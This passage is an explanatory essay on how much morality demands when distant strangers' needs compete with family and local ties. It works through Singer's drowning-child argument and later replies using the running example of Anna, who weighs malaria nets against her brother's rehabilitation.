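# The demands of morality when distant needs compete with local attachments

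## The decision and the words needed to discuss it

Moral philosophers have long asked how much people must do for strangers in need, and how far they may put themselves, their families and their communities first. The present debate goes back to 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer compared people who don't give to famine relief with someone who lets a child drown in a pond to keep their clothes clean. Philosophers have since argued over whether the comparison holds and, if it does, how much of their money, time and loyalty people would still be free to direct as they choose.

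Anna, an invented but fairly ordinary person, takes home $60,000 a year. Necessities and existing commitments use up $36,000, which leaves $24,000. Her brother needs $6,000 for rehabilitation that would let him work again. The night shelter in her town, where she volunteers, is seeking money. She also knows that a malaria charity can avert a death for about $5,500. *Our Top Charities* (2025), a guide from GiveWell, a group that researches which charities do the most per dollar, gives that estimate for the mosquito nets GiveWell directed money to between 2022 and 2024.

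If Anna spent all $24,000 on nets, she would avert about four deaths. If she paid for her brother's rehabilitation first, the remaining $18,000 would avert about three. So if she helps her brother, roughly one more stranger dies. Much of the dispute is about whether to describe her choice in this uncomfortable way.

Anna's situation raises four questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much of the $24,000, if any, she must give up when she could spend it on a holiday or a pension. The second is whether she may put her brother ahead of strangers who need the money more. The third is whether to stop on nights when someone right in front of her needs help, such as a man who has collapsed on the pavement outside the shelter. The fourth is where any money she gives away should go.

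Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone might think that Anna may keep every dollar, but that if she gives, it would be a mistake to give where the money does little. Someone else might put her brother first and still think she owes strangers most of what is left. Many people believe that she must stop for the man on the pavement but need never send a cheque abroad.

### What Anna must do and what she may do

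Philosophers use a few everyday words more strictly than most people do. An act is wrong if Anna must not do it. Taking $20 from the shelter's donation tin would be wrong, for example. An act is required if not doing it would be wrong. If she has promised to cover Friday's shift, she is required to turn up. Every act that isn't wrong is permitted. This includes required acts and the many acts she may either do or not do, like spending a free Saturday in the garden.

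In 1958 the British philosopher J. O. Urmson pointed out that this scheme has a gap. A soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him does nothing wrong, and nobody thinks he has to do it, but "permitted" seems a poor word for his act, since it also describes ordinary acts like gardening. Philosophers call acts like the soldier's supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) it first appears in the Latin New Testament, in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Used broadly, it also covers smaller acts, such as Anna taking a sick colleague's night shift on top of her own, though some philosophers would keep the term for acts that involve great sacrifice or risk.

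Not everyone has accepted that such acts exist. Catholic theologians distinguished precepts, which bind every believer, from counsels, which point a few people towards something better, and they counted Jesus's advice to sell everything and give to the poor as a counsel. Luther and Calvin rejected the category. They thought that nobody, not even a saint, does all that duty requires, so nobody can exceed it. Much of the argument about Anna is a secular version of this dispute, over whether giving away most of her $24,000 would be her duty or more than her duty.

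A wrong act is also not always blameworthy. Suppose Anna checks a charity carefully, gives it $5,500, and later learns that its records were forged. Given the facts, perhaps she ought to have sent the money elsewhere, but few people would blame her.

The demandingness of a moral view is how much it requires people to give up in order to act rightly. Philosophers count only losses to the person who has the duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains why with a case in which you could give up your life to save two strangers. A duty to save them would be demanding because it would require your death. If you may refuse, the strangers' deaths are terrible, but the permission isn't demanding on them because it requires nothing of them. The loss to Anna's brother is harder to classify. He is the one who loses the chance to work again, but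 philosophers who think Anna may give extra weight to people close to her would also count that loss on her side.

### Impartial and partial

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined a person as impartial towards a group, in some respect, if what they do in that respect doesn't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. So we can't say whether Anna is impartial without specifying towards whom and about what. She is impartial towards the shelter's guests when she hands out beds in order of arrival, whether or not she likes them. On the way home she phones her own brother and nobody else's, and no one would object to that partiality.

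Impartiality in this bare sense isn't always good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin to decide whether he or his brother gets it. The coin favours neither son, but the parent has still wronged the one who was promised the heirloom.

By impartiality, moral philosophers usually mean something more substantial, that everyone's good matters equally. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view ... of the Universe". Most people will agree that a child in Burkina Faso matters as much as a child in Anna's street. It is a further step to say that Anna must therefore act as if she had no particular tie to anybody. Thomas Nagel, for example, accepts Sidgwick's point about equal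 importance but doubts that it should govern everything we do. In ordinary life we expect strict impartiality mainly of people in certain roles, such as judges and umpires. It would be corrupt for a judge to give her brother a lighter sentence, but it is usually good of her to pay for his medical treatment.

### Consequentialism and its rivals

Standard consequentialism holds that the right act is always the one with the best results overall, counting everyone's good equally, including the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of replacing dirty but serviceable shoes with a new $100 pair when a charity could use the $100 to save a life. On this view, buying the shoes is wrong. By the estimate above, saving a life costs far more than $100, which makes the sacrifice larger but doesn't change the reasoning. The same reasoning applies beyond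 luxuries. An evening of television is wrong if Anna could do more good at the shelter, and even the evening at the shelter is wrong if she could do still more good by delivering medical aid overseas.

Critics say this view permits too much, since it would allow killing or lying whenever the results were even slightly better. They also say it demands too much of the person acting. This second complaint is the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral view is mistaken if it requires too much sacrifice.

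The main rivals are deontological theories, which the encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) describes as defending the intrinsic rightness and wrongness of actions. Suppose Anna could do slightly more good by breaking her promise to cover Friday's shift and going to a fundraising dinner, even after allowing for her colleagues' annoyance and loss of trust in her. A standard consequentialist concludes that she should go to the dinner. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought that the promise itself counts, in addition to the consequences of breaking it.

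Other theories fall in between. Rule consequentialists, of whom Brad Hooker is the best known, judge an act by the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. On this view, Anna would ask what rule about giving would work best if nine people in ten had grown up with it, and she would follow that rule even when breaking it would do more good.

Rejecting consequentialism does not by itself free Anna from heavy demands. Ross believed in duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held that when no such duty stands in the way, you must produce as much good as you can. Under his theory, Anna must not lie to raise money for mosquito nets, but she may still have to pay for a great many of them.

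### What imagined cases are for

Philosophers argue about these questions largely by inventing cases. Real decisions have too many features at once for us to tell which ones matter, so a philosopher describes a simple situation, stipulates the facts, and asks what the person in it should do. The philosopher then changes one fact and asks again to see whether the answer changes.

In 1793, William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can save either Fénelon, an archbishop whose writing will improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid, but not both. Godwin thought you should save the archbishop. In a second version, the chambermaid is your wife or mother. Godwin thought this changed nothing, and asked what magic there is in the pronoun "my". Most readers think it changes a great deal. Because the two versions differ only in the relationship, these readers can be fairly sure that they are responding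 to it.

A case like this can seriously undermine a general principle. If Godwin is right about the archbishop's books, anyone who is certain that you may save your mother can't consistently believe that the right act is always the one that does the most good. Comparing cases can also undermine a verdict, because if you judge two cases differently and can find no difference between them that matters, you have to give up one of the verdicts.

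Cases can also mislead, sometimes because of how they are built. Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who objects to chemical weapons and could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job, so George could slow the work by accepting. Williams found it absurd to require him to accept. But George thinks that accepting would be wrong, not just that he may refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands points out that the example therefore mixes two complaints about consequentialism, that it demands too much and that it permits too much, so a reader who shares Williams's reaction can't tell which complaint it supports.

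A strong reaction to a case may also be no more than habit or self-interest. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, the American philosopher Shelly Kagan complains that almost everybody accepts limits on what morality can require without defending them, and he dismisses this as "intuition mongering". His request for reasons is fair, but it applies to his own side too. Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally also ultimately rests on seeming evident to people. The disagreement is over which intuitions to trust when a general principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case.

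### Two extremes

At one end is the view that our only duty to strangers is not to harm them. In *We don't owe them a thing!*, Jan Narveson (2003) defends this view for people who are distant from us. Narveson holds that our basic duties are to avoid inflicting evils on people, and that others may enforce only these duties with threats of punishment. On this view, Anna would do nothing wrong whether she kept the whole $24,000 or gave it all away, since Narveson rejects a duty to give but does not object to charity.

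If we have no duty to aid, Anna may walk past the man on the pavement without calling an ambulance, even if she has a working phone in her hand and would lose nothing by calling. Few people can believe that. The appeal to punishment doesn't help much either, because it may be wrong to force Anna to give and also wrong of her not to. Kagan makes the same point against another author, arguing that a person may have a duty to make a sacrifice even if society may not impose it.

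At the other end is the view that strangers count exactly as much as you and the people close to you in everything you do. Singer's strongest version would have Anna give until giving more would cause her as much suffering as it relieved. She would give away the $24,000 and then start on the $36,000, moving somewhere cheaper and giving up whatever she could. Her brother's need would still count, but only for what the rehabilitation would do for him, and averting a death for slightly less money would probably outweigh it.

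Like Singer, Kagan (1989) defends a morality this demanding in *The limits of morality*. He accepts that it strikes nearly everyone as outrageous, and answers that it is "deeply counterintuitive. But it is true." Some who agree with him suspect that well-off people call the view absurd because they would have to give up their comforts. That may explain some of the resistance, but people also recoil from what the view would do to others. A parent would be forbidden to feed her own children if the food would do more good for hungrier strangers, and most of us would find a parent monstrous, rich or poor, if she regarded her child as one among millions. The view also leaves no room for supererogatory acts, so Anna could give away half her income and still be doing wrong every day.

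Neither extreme has many followers. Berkey (2012), who argues against moderate views in *Against Moderate Morality*, reports that most philosophers are drawn to some form of moderation about what morality demands. Robert Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, observes that Singer's conclusion conflicts with how most affluent Westerners think and behave. He adds that most thoughtful people are equally unhappy with "yuppie ethics", his name for the view that a few coins in a collection bucket at Christmas fulfill our whole duty. This doesn't refute either extreme, since most people could be wrong.

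It is also hard to reject one extreme without sliding into the other. Kagan calls ordinary morality "precariously perched between two extremes" and shows how an argument can dislodge it. Suppose someone tells Anna that she needn't give everything away because morality only secures the minimum that a society needs to survive. That argument would let her keep her money, but it would also excuse her from calling the ambulance, because society would survive if she didn't.

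## Working through the drowning-child argument

Nearly everyone agrees that Anna must call an ambulance for the man on the pavement. Singer starts from this kind of agreement and tries to show that people who accept such a duty should also accept that Anna must give away a good part of her money.

Singer wrote the argument in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, which Singer compared with the more than £275 million it had already spent on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Few individuals had given large sums or pressed their governments to do more. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972), Singer blamed this partly on how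 people in rich countries think about morality. They regard famine relief as charity, so they praise those who give and see nothing wrong in not giving.

### The strong and moderate principles

Singer didn't number his premises, and he left one of them unstated, but the argument comes to this:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they have too little food, no shelter or no medical care.
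2. If we have the power to prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it.
3. By giving to famine relief, we can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. Therefore, we ought to give to famine relief.

Singer offers no argument for premise 1 and tells anyone who disagrees with it to read no further. Premise 3 depends on what aid achieves, which some critics dispute. Most opponents attack premise 2, which philosophers call the strong principle.

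Singer counts a sacrifice as being of "comparable moral importance" if it means causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. A person can therefore accept the strong principle without being a consequentialist. If Anna could pay for mosquito nets only by robbing the shelter, the principle wouldn't necessarily require her to do it. The principle also requires her only to prevent bad things, whereas some utilitarians would have her work full time to increase the balance of happiness over misery, even in a world without famine. Singer concedes that his position doesn't require this in all circumstances. The difference has little practical effect on Anna in the present world, where so many deaths are preventable.

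Singer then says that a weaker principle would be enough for his argument. According to this moderate principle, if we have the power to prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to prevent it. It never requires Anna to give up anything important, whereas the strong principle can require this of her to prevent something worse.

Suppose Anna had planned to spend $5,500 of her $24,000 on clothes she doesn't need, meals out and a replacement for a phone that still works. She had also planned to pay $6,000 for her brother's rehabilitation and put the remaining $12,500 into her pension.

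The moderate principle requires her to give up the clothes, the meals and the phone, and so to avert about one death. She may pay for her brother. She may also save for old age, though it is less clear that every dollar of the $12,500 protects something significant. Defenders of the argument accept that there is a grey area. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, a study guide to the essay, puts designer clothes at one end and a good life for one's own child at the other. It suggests that people who think designer clothes are vital to their identity ask whether they would sooner watch a child drown than give them up. This is the wrong test for the moderate principle, because most people would also give up their wedding photographs to save a child, and wedding photographs do matter. The test shows that something matters less than a child's life, which is relevant only to the strong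 principle.

The strong principle also requires her to give the pension money, because $12,500 would avert about two deaths and a more comfortable old age isn't comparably important. It probably requires her to give the money for her brother as well, and then some of the $36,000 she lives on. Singer thinks she must keep giving at least until she begins to cause serious suffering to herself or her dependents, and perhaps beyond that.

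The argument seems to have an absurd result, because if everyone gave so much, the refugees would have more money than they could use and much of the sacrifice would be wasted. Singer answers that this would happen only if everyone gave at the same moment without expecting others to give. People actually give at different times, and those who give later can see how much is still needed. If Anna's neighbours had already paid for all the nets, she would have no duty to buy more.

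### What the pond case can prove

Singer illustrates his principle by imagining that he walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out. His clothes will get muddy, but that is insignificant compared with the child's death.

The drowning-child case makes Singer's principle plausible, because nearly everyone agrees that you must save the child and the principle explains why they are right. Anyone who thinks that you must save the child but needn't donate also has to name a morally relevant difference between the two. Singer argues that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help is such a difference, and later philosophers have proposed several others. If one of these proposals succeeds, the principle needs amending as well, because it makes no allowance for the difference.

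The pond case supports the strong principle much less than the moderate one. Singer introduced it in 1972 as an application of the moderate principle, which he had just stated. The rescuer only gets muddy clothes, so the case doesn't show what we must do when the sacrifice is large. The strong principle implies that you must wade in, but so do the moderate principle and a rule that you must save a life whenever it costs you less than a day's pay. Showing that Anna must give up her pension requires another argument.

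One way to make the drowning-child case more like a donation is to make the rescue more expensive. A donation that averts a death costs about $5,500, so Anna should have to ruin $5,500 worth of clothes. The study guide has a version with a suit worth several thousand dollars, and the duty to save the child still seems to hold. The American philosopher Peter Unger went much further. In his example, Bob has put most of his savings into a rare Bugatti that he can't insure and plans to sell when he retires. He sees a runaway train heading for a child on the track. He can divert the train onto a siding, but it would then destroy his car. Bob can't be certain that the child will be killed, because the child might notice the train in time, and he leaves the switch alone. Singer retells the story in the 2019 edition of *The Life You Can Save* and reports that people almost always say Bob acted badly.

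If they are right, a duty to save a life can cost someone a secure retirement. Bob's case therefore supports a far more demanding duty than the pond does, and it is a serious problem for the view that morality requires us to give up only our spare change. *If Oxfam ran the world*, in the London Review of Books, reports Unger's conclusion that relatively affluent people must give away most of their money and property, and most of what comes to them in future. But Bob loses his car only once, so his case doesn't settle whether Anna must keep making sacrifices for as long as there are people to save.

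Singer warns in the 2019 edition that "analogies and stories can be pushed too far". He accepts that saving a child you can see, when nobody else can do it, is different from donating, and he asks readers to judge the principle on its merits. The principle then rests mainly on the Golden Rule, which he takes to mean that we must count other people's desires as if they were our own. Anyone who already accepts this will find the strong principle hard to resist, but someone who thinks, like Nagel, that everyone matters equally and that this shouldn't govern everything we do has no new reason to change their mind.

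Singer's argument faces a further difficulty about which judgments he may appeal to. Most people judge that you must save the child and that you may keep your money. Singer relies on the judgment about the child and sets aside the one about money. To justify this, he borrows Urmson's idea that a society can't survive unless its members refrain from killing and stealing, but can survive if they ignore famines abroad. This may explain why people condemn thieves and not those who give nothing, but Singer rightly points out that explaining the attitude doesn't justify it. However, a society also does better if its members rescue each other's children, so the same kind of explanation might account for our certainty that we must save the child.

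### Whether we must help at all

The pond case works best against people who, like Narveson, think that our only duty to strangers is not to harm them. Narveson accepts that we owe compensation to people we harm, wherever they live. But he thinks it is generally not our fault when people are worse off than we could have made them.

Narveson (2004), in *Welfare and Wealth, Poverty and Justice in Today's World*, also argues that the world's poor differ from disaster victims in that they have less-developed technology, and that free trade would help them more than aid. He may be right about how countries become rich, but a child at risk of malaria this year can't wait for that, and a bed net would help her now.

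Some libertarians think common sense supports their view. A blogger for Econlib (2012), an economics website, points out that you may not murder, attack, enslave or rob a stranger, but you are probably within your rights if you refuse a beggar. Even if refusing is wrong, the beggar may not mug you.

The blogger recognises that the pond is a common challenge to the view that our only duty is not to harm people. The passer-by didn't push the child in, and the child is no worse off than if nobody had come along, so on this view the passer-by may walk on. The study guide adds that he may even sit down and eat popcorn while he watches. Almost nobody can accept this, or that Anna may walk past the man on the pavement.

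A libertarian could reply that the passer-by does wrong but that nobody may force him to act. Gilabert, in *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge*, describes the dispute as one over whether society may enforce any duties beyond the duty not to harm. Singer needs only the concession that the passer-by does wrong, because he is asking what people should choose to do with their money. He says explicitly that he isn't arguing for higher taxes.

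Another libertarian reply accepts a limited duty to rescue. In an exchange on Econlib, the libertarian Matt Zwolinski says his opponent's strongest point is that you can live a rich, normal life while rescuing every drowning child who crosses your path, but trying to rescue every starving child in the world would consume your life. This is a much better objection than Narveson's because it is consistent with the obvious judgment that you should save the child in the pond.

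Singer also argues, on grounds Narveson would have to accept, that people in rich countries owe the poor compensation if they have harmed them. His examples include industrial fleets that have emptied the waters off Senegal, where local people used to live by fishing, and greenhouse gases. By his figures, nearly half of the greenhouse gases now in the atmosphere came from the United States and Europe, while Africa has produced less than 3% of the emissions from burning fuel since 1751. This is a strong argument for some payments, but it leads to a different duty, because what Anna owed would depend on her share of the harm and would go to the people harmed. She might owe money to a Senegalese fisherman and nothing to a child with malaria whose illness she did nothing to cause.

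### How Singer restated the argument

Singer has changed the wording of the argument several times. In his 1979 textbook *Practical Ethics*, he concluded only that we ought to prevent some extreme poverty. This conclusion is easy to accept, but it doesn't specify how much we must prevent or how. Anna could satisfy its literal wording by making one small gift.

The first edition of *The Life You Can Save* (2009) concludes much more pointedly that anyone who doesn't donate to aid agencies is doing something wrong. Singer also replaced "comparable moral importance" with "nearly as important", which gives Anna slightly more room because she may stop when her loss comes close to the loss she would prevent. He deliberately leaves the phrase vague and trusts readers to be honest about which of their possessions are nearly as important as a child's life. But he says you don't have to save other people's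 children if you could do so only by neglecting your own.

In the 2019 edition of *The Life You Can Save*, Singer changed "aid agencies" to "effective charities". The older premise, that donating to aid agencies prevents deaths, was easy to object to because some agencies achieve nothing.

*Rethinking Singer* (Luczak, 2025) argues that the drowning-child argument is invalid, though even its critics usually grant that its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Luczak first notes that the premises don't include the claim that anyone is actually dying from lack of food, shelter or medical care, which Singer could easily add. He sees a larger gap in the fact that donating money is only one way to prevent such deaths. Someone could instead prevent something bad, as the principle requires, by going abroad to help people directly, starting a charity, donating blood or an organ,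 or campaigning for better economic policies.

Singer can partly answer this. Suppose Anna spends her evenings on a campaign that prevents some deaths. Other children are still dying of malaria, and she still has her $24,000. If the principle applies to each death she could prevent, it still requires her to buy nets. The campaign would excuse her only if it needed the money, because then she could not donate without sacrificing something just as important, and the premise that she can would be false. Luczak's objection therefore succeeds mainly where Anna could save the same people another way, for example by delivering the nets herself.

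Luczak also tries to repair the argument. In his version, it is wrong not to prevent some of this suffering and death when you can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important. He adds that you ought to help in the most effective way, and that certain aid agencies are the most effective. It does follow from these premises that you ought to donate to those agencies.

Adding the premise that we should help in the most effective way creates a problem for Singer. He wants premises that people of any moral outlook would accept, and this one sounds a lot like utilitarianism. If Singer has to rely on it, Luczak says, he might as well argue from utilitarianism directly. Luczak also thinks the premise is false. Suppose Anna believes unjust institutions cause most extreme poverty, and working to reform them is a large part of who she is. She gives $5,500 to a group that campaigns for reform.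 If nets would do more to prevent deaths, the premise implies that her gift was wrong. Luczak thinks this is too much to ask of someone who is already doing a great deal of good, and that it would make people mere channels for moving goods to those who need them most.

Neri makes a similar complaint in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, a hostile 2026 review of a book about the pond case, asking which charity the abolitionists should have donated to. That is a fair question for anybody who thinks donations can solve everything, but Singer's 1972 essay doesn't treat donating as the only response to a famine. He also criticised people for not writing to their representatives or demonstrating.

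Luczak concludes that we must help people in need when it takes little or no sacrifice, but that we needn't donate as long as we help in some meaningful way and can justify our choice. On this view, we still can't buy the phone, the clothes and the meals while doing nothing for anyone. But Anna's nights at the shelter may be enough, which Singer would never accept. The gap in the logic isn't enough to support Luczak's conclusion. He also assumes that our duty covers only small sacrifices, and he gives weight to the commitments that make us who we are.

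### What Singer asks people to give

Singer asks for far less in practice than his argument requires. In the 2019 edition he proposes that financially comfortable people give about 5% of their income, on a scale from 1% for Americans who earn between $40,000 and $81,000 to half of any income above $53 million. If Anna earns $75,000 before tax, he would ask her for $750 a year. Giving that much would avert about one death every seven years, while giving as much as the strong principle requires would avert more than four a year.

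Singer separates what a person ought to do from what it is useful to tell people to do. If he told everyone to give until they were close to poverty, few would listen and the poor would get less. He therefore advocates the level he expects to raise the most money, and he thinks public praise and blame should follow this level too. Someone who gives well above what people like her usually give would deserve praise, even though she could still give more without losing anything nearly as important as a life.

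Singer had already drawn this distinction in his 1972 essay. He noted that a proposal to give away half one's income sounds absurd in a society that thinks a rich man generous for giving 5%, and he suspected that people would give more if those around them expected it. He added that this mattered for what we should require of others but had no bearing on what we ourselves ought to do. In the 2019 edition, he writes that human nature may explain why he doesn't donate all his spare cash but doesn't justify it. So Anna can't read the 1% figure as permission to keep the rest, because it is what Singer thinks others should ask of her.

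Singer's essay inspired Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they think will use it best. By its count, 11,189 people have taken the pledge. If Anna joined them, she would give $7,500 a year, enough to avert at least one death each year, and would still have $16,500 of her original $24,000.

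## Checking whether distance and visibility change the duty

Saving a child from a pond differs from donating to a malaria charity in at least half a dozen ways. The child is a few yards away, you can see them, nobody else is there to help, and you know who will live if you act. None of this is true when Anna sends money abroad. To find out whether any of these differences means she may keep her money, philosophers vary one and hold the others fixed.

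The comparison must also hold the cost fixed, since muddy clothes are a trivial loss and $5,500 is not. Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, does this in his 2023 book *The Rules of Rescue*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares Pond, in which rescuing one person costs you $6,000, with Charity, in which you save a life by donating. He considers distance, how vividly the need strikes you, whether you are the only possible helper, whether injustice caused the need, and whether your help goes to one person or spreads over many. He argues that none of these can make it wrong to refuse in Pond but permissible in Charity.

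### Physical distance

In 1972, Singer saw no moral difference between helping a neighbour's child ten yards away and helping "a Bengali whose name I shall never know, ten thousand miles away". He allowed that we may understand a nearby person's needs better and find it easier to help them, which would be a reason to help people nearby first. But this reason depends on how much good the help does, so it favours the distant person whenever help does more good far away.

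The American philosopher Frances Kamm thinks distance matters in itself, and she designed two cases to isolate its effect. In Near Alone, you are visiting a foreign country and walk past a pond where many children are drowning. Only you can save one of them, by putting the $500 in your pocket into a machine that triggers rescue equipment, which will certainly scoop the child out. In Far Alone, you are also visiting a foreign country, but you know that many children are drowning in a distant part of it. Again, only you can save one, by putting $500 into a machine. Cost, certainty, nationality and the number of possible helpers are the same in both cases. Kamm judges that the duty is stronger in Near Alone, and many readers agree.

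Her explanation starts from the fact that each of us has a point of view. A University of Southampton teaching page about the pond case summarises her view that, from a human being's perspective, what is close "looms larger" than what is far away. Morality lets us act from this perspective, but if we do, we acquire strong duties to the people near us. Anna, for example, gives her own life more weight than an impartial observer would when she keeps money that strangers need more. If her perspective permits her to do that, she can't then ignore the man who has collapsed at her feet.

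This compromise has some appeal, but it doesn't obviously favour people who are physically close. Anna's brother may live 300 miles away, and a phone call from him will matter more to her than the troubles of a stranger in the next building. If her duty comes from her perspective, it ought to follow her concern and attention, which often have little to do with location.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues more directly against the role of distance in *More Drowning Children*, on Astral Codex Ten. A surgeon is using a robot to operate on an unconscious patient in China when the only other person in the room, a medical student, starts to choke. The surgeon can make the robot perform the Heimlich manoeuvre, but resetting it afterwards will take five minutes and make the surgeon late for lunch. Obviously the surgeon must save the student, although they are thousands of miles apart. Alexander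 expects the reply that the surgeon is in a sense in China, through the robot, so he adds a case without a robot. You are in New York at three in the morning, watching two people in Dublin over a video link, when one of them starts choking. The other doesn't know the manoeuvre, but you could talk them through it. You have to help, even though you are cold and want to go home.

Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, offers an answer to the robot case. She rejects what she calls the Standard View, on which the only distance that could matter is the distance between the helper and the stranger in need. Agents can also be near to or far from other things. The surgeon's robot is next to the student, so someone who thinks nearness matters could say that the surgeon has the stronger duty because his means of helping is there. But the same reasoning covers many other cases. A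 charity worker with a box of nets may be standing beside the child whom Anna's money would protect, and it isn't clear why the robot brings the surgeon close while the nets don't bring Anna close.

In *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments* (2013), the psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann found that the nearness of the agent's means affected judgments of obligation only so far as it suggested that the agent could help effectively or was personally involved. In five other experiments, they studied the distance between agent and victim. People near us also tend to belong to our group, and we usually learn about their needs more directly and can help them more effectively. Once Nagel and Waldmann removed these differences from the scenarios, distance had no effect on how strongly people thought the agent had to help. They used Bayesian statistics,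 which, unlike an ordinary significance test, can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

Given these results, something other than distance probably produces the different reactions to Near Alone and Far Alone. One possible cause is that the traveller sees the children in Near Alone but only knows about them in Far Alone.

A duty that grows with nearness would also have strange political effects. Hartford, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, points out that it would place the greatest obligation to refugees on the countries closest to them, even if other countries could do much more. It would also give refugees a reason to make dangerous journeys, because arriving would strengthen their claims. A rich country could reduce what it owed by keeping people away. This doesn't prove that distance is irrelevant, but people could escape a duty that depended on distance by moving away,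 which seems wrong when the duty is to a dying person.

### Seeing who needs help

Suppose you see a child drowning in a pond. Now suppose instead that you are beside a covered water tank when a reliable alarm signals that a child has fallen in, and you can drain the tank by pulling a lever. You can't see or hear the child, but that doesn't excuse walking away. Sight usually matters because it lets us know that the need is real, and a reliable alarm does that just as well. Your duty would be the same if three children had been playing by the tank and the alarm didn't show which one had fallen in.

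Peter Unger thinks we tolerate not giving largely because we can't see the people in need. He compares two cases. In the Vintage Sedan, your one luxury is an old Mercedes you have restored to perfect condition. On a quiet road you meet a man who has cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing. He won't die, but he will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away, and his blood would do over $5,000 of damage to the seats. You leave him there and he loses the leg. In the Envelope, UNICEF asks you for $100. You know that if you don't send it, over thirty more children will soon die. You throw the letter away, and they die.

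Most people condemn the driver and think that the person who threw away the letter did nothing very wrong. Yet all the factors we normally consider make the driver's conduct less wrong. Helping would have cost the driver much more, and the injured man was partly to blame and risked losing a leg rather than his life. Unger concludes that our reaction depends on how conspicuous the need is, and he doesn't think this should matter.

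The Envelope puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $3, but GiveWell's estimate for nets is more than 1,600 times higher. Even so, if Anna must accept $5,000 of damage to save a trespasser's leg, it is hard to see why she may refuse to give $5,500 to save a child's life. A better reply to Unger is that the two cases differ in many ways, so our different reactions don't show that conspicuousness is responsible. For example, the wounded man has asked this driver for help and nobody else is on the road, which may be why leaving him seems so bad.

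For a long time, psychologists seemed to have good evidence that people help victims they can picture more than victims they can't. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to a charity that fights hunger. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. The researchers warned that identifiable victims are likely to get too much of the available money.

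Later research has found little or no effect from identifying a victim. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The correlation was almost zero in the three experiments best able to detect it, one of which had 12,802 participants. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. Maier and colleagues estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.3%.

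In a 2005 experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked 120 people about donating towards the treatment of one sick child or eight, and found that a name and photograph raised donations only when there was a single child. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 American participants, after exclusions. Participants read about one child or eight who would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a drug, and some also saw names and pictures. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a detectable difference, alone or in combination, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original one.

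People seem to feel more when they have a person to think about. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes experiments in which identifying a victim made participants more emotional but not more willing to give. In one experiment, participants were willing to give less after reading a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer than after reading a description of a hospital's work.

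Unger therefore can't cite the identifiable-victim effect as solid proof that we are biased towards people we can picture. But the experiments don't test his cases very well. A photograph in an online survey is much less striking than a bleeding man at the side of the road. The participants also decided how much to give, and someone can think two gifts are equally obligatory while making only one.

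The same question arises in medicine, where hospitals often spend a great deal to save a patient from imminent death when the money could do more good elsewhere. People commonly explain this by pointing out that the patient is identifiable. Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, accepts that we seem to have an obligation to rescue such patients, but rejects this explanation and looks for others. This approach is reasonable for the pond too, because even if seeing the child doesn't matter, the judgment that you must save the child may still be correct for some other reason.

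### Other people who could help

Suppose that you and a stranger are standing by the pond. If the stranger rescues the child, you no longer have to, but if the stranger just stands there, you have to go in, just as you would if you were alone. Your duty depends on whether the child still needs rescuing, and the mere presence of someone else who could help doesn't change it.

Alexander illustrates this with an extreme case. You are catering a "Sociopathic Jerks Convention", and a child is drowning in the lake. A poll has established that none of the thousand delegates on the lawn will help. As he writes in Astral Codex Ten, they "might as well be furniture". Anna is in much the same position when millions of people could pay for nets but don't. She has less to do only if others are likely to step in. If there were an even chance that another donor would have paid for the same nets, her $5,500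 would avert about half a death on average.

A more promising view is that Anna has to do her share but not anyone else's. In 1972 Singer considered a version of this view, which held that if everyone in his position gave £5 to Bengal, there would be enough, so he didn't have to give more. He answered that not everyone was giving £5, and he couldn't assume they were when deciding what he should do.

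The philosopher Liam Murphy has since defended the limit. He argues that you must do only as much as you would have to do if everyone did their duty. If Anna's share of a fully funded effort against extreme poverty came to the $750 a year that Singer suggests in public, she could stop there, however many children still needed help. His main reason is that it would be unfair for your duty to grow because others neglect theirs.

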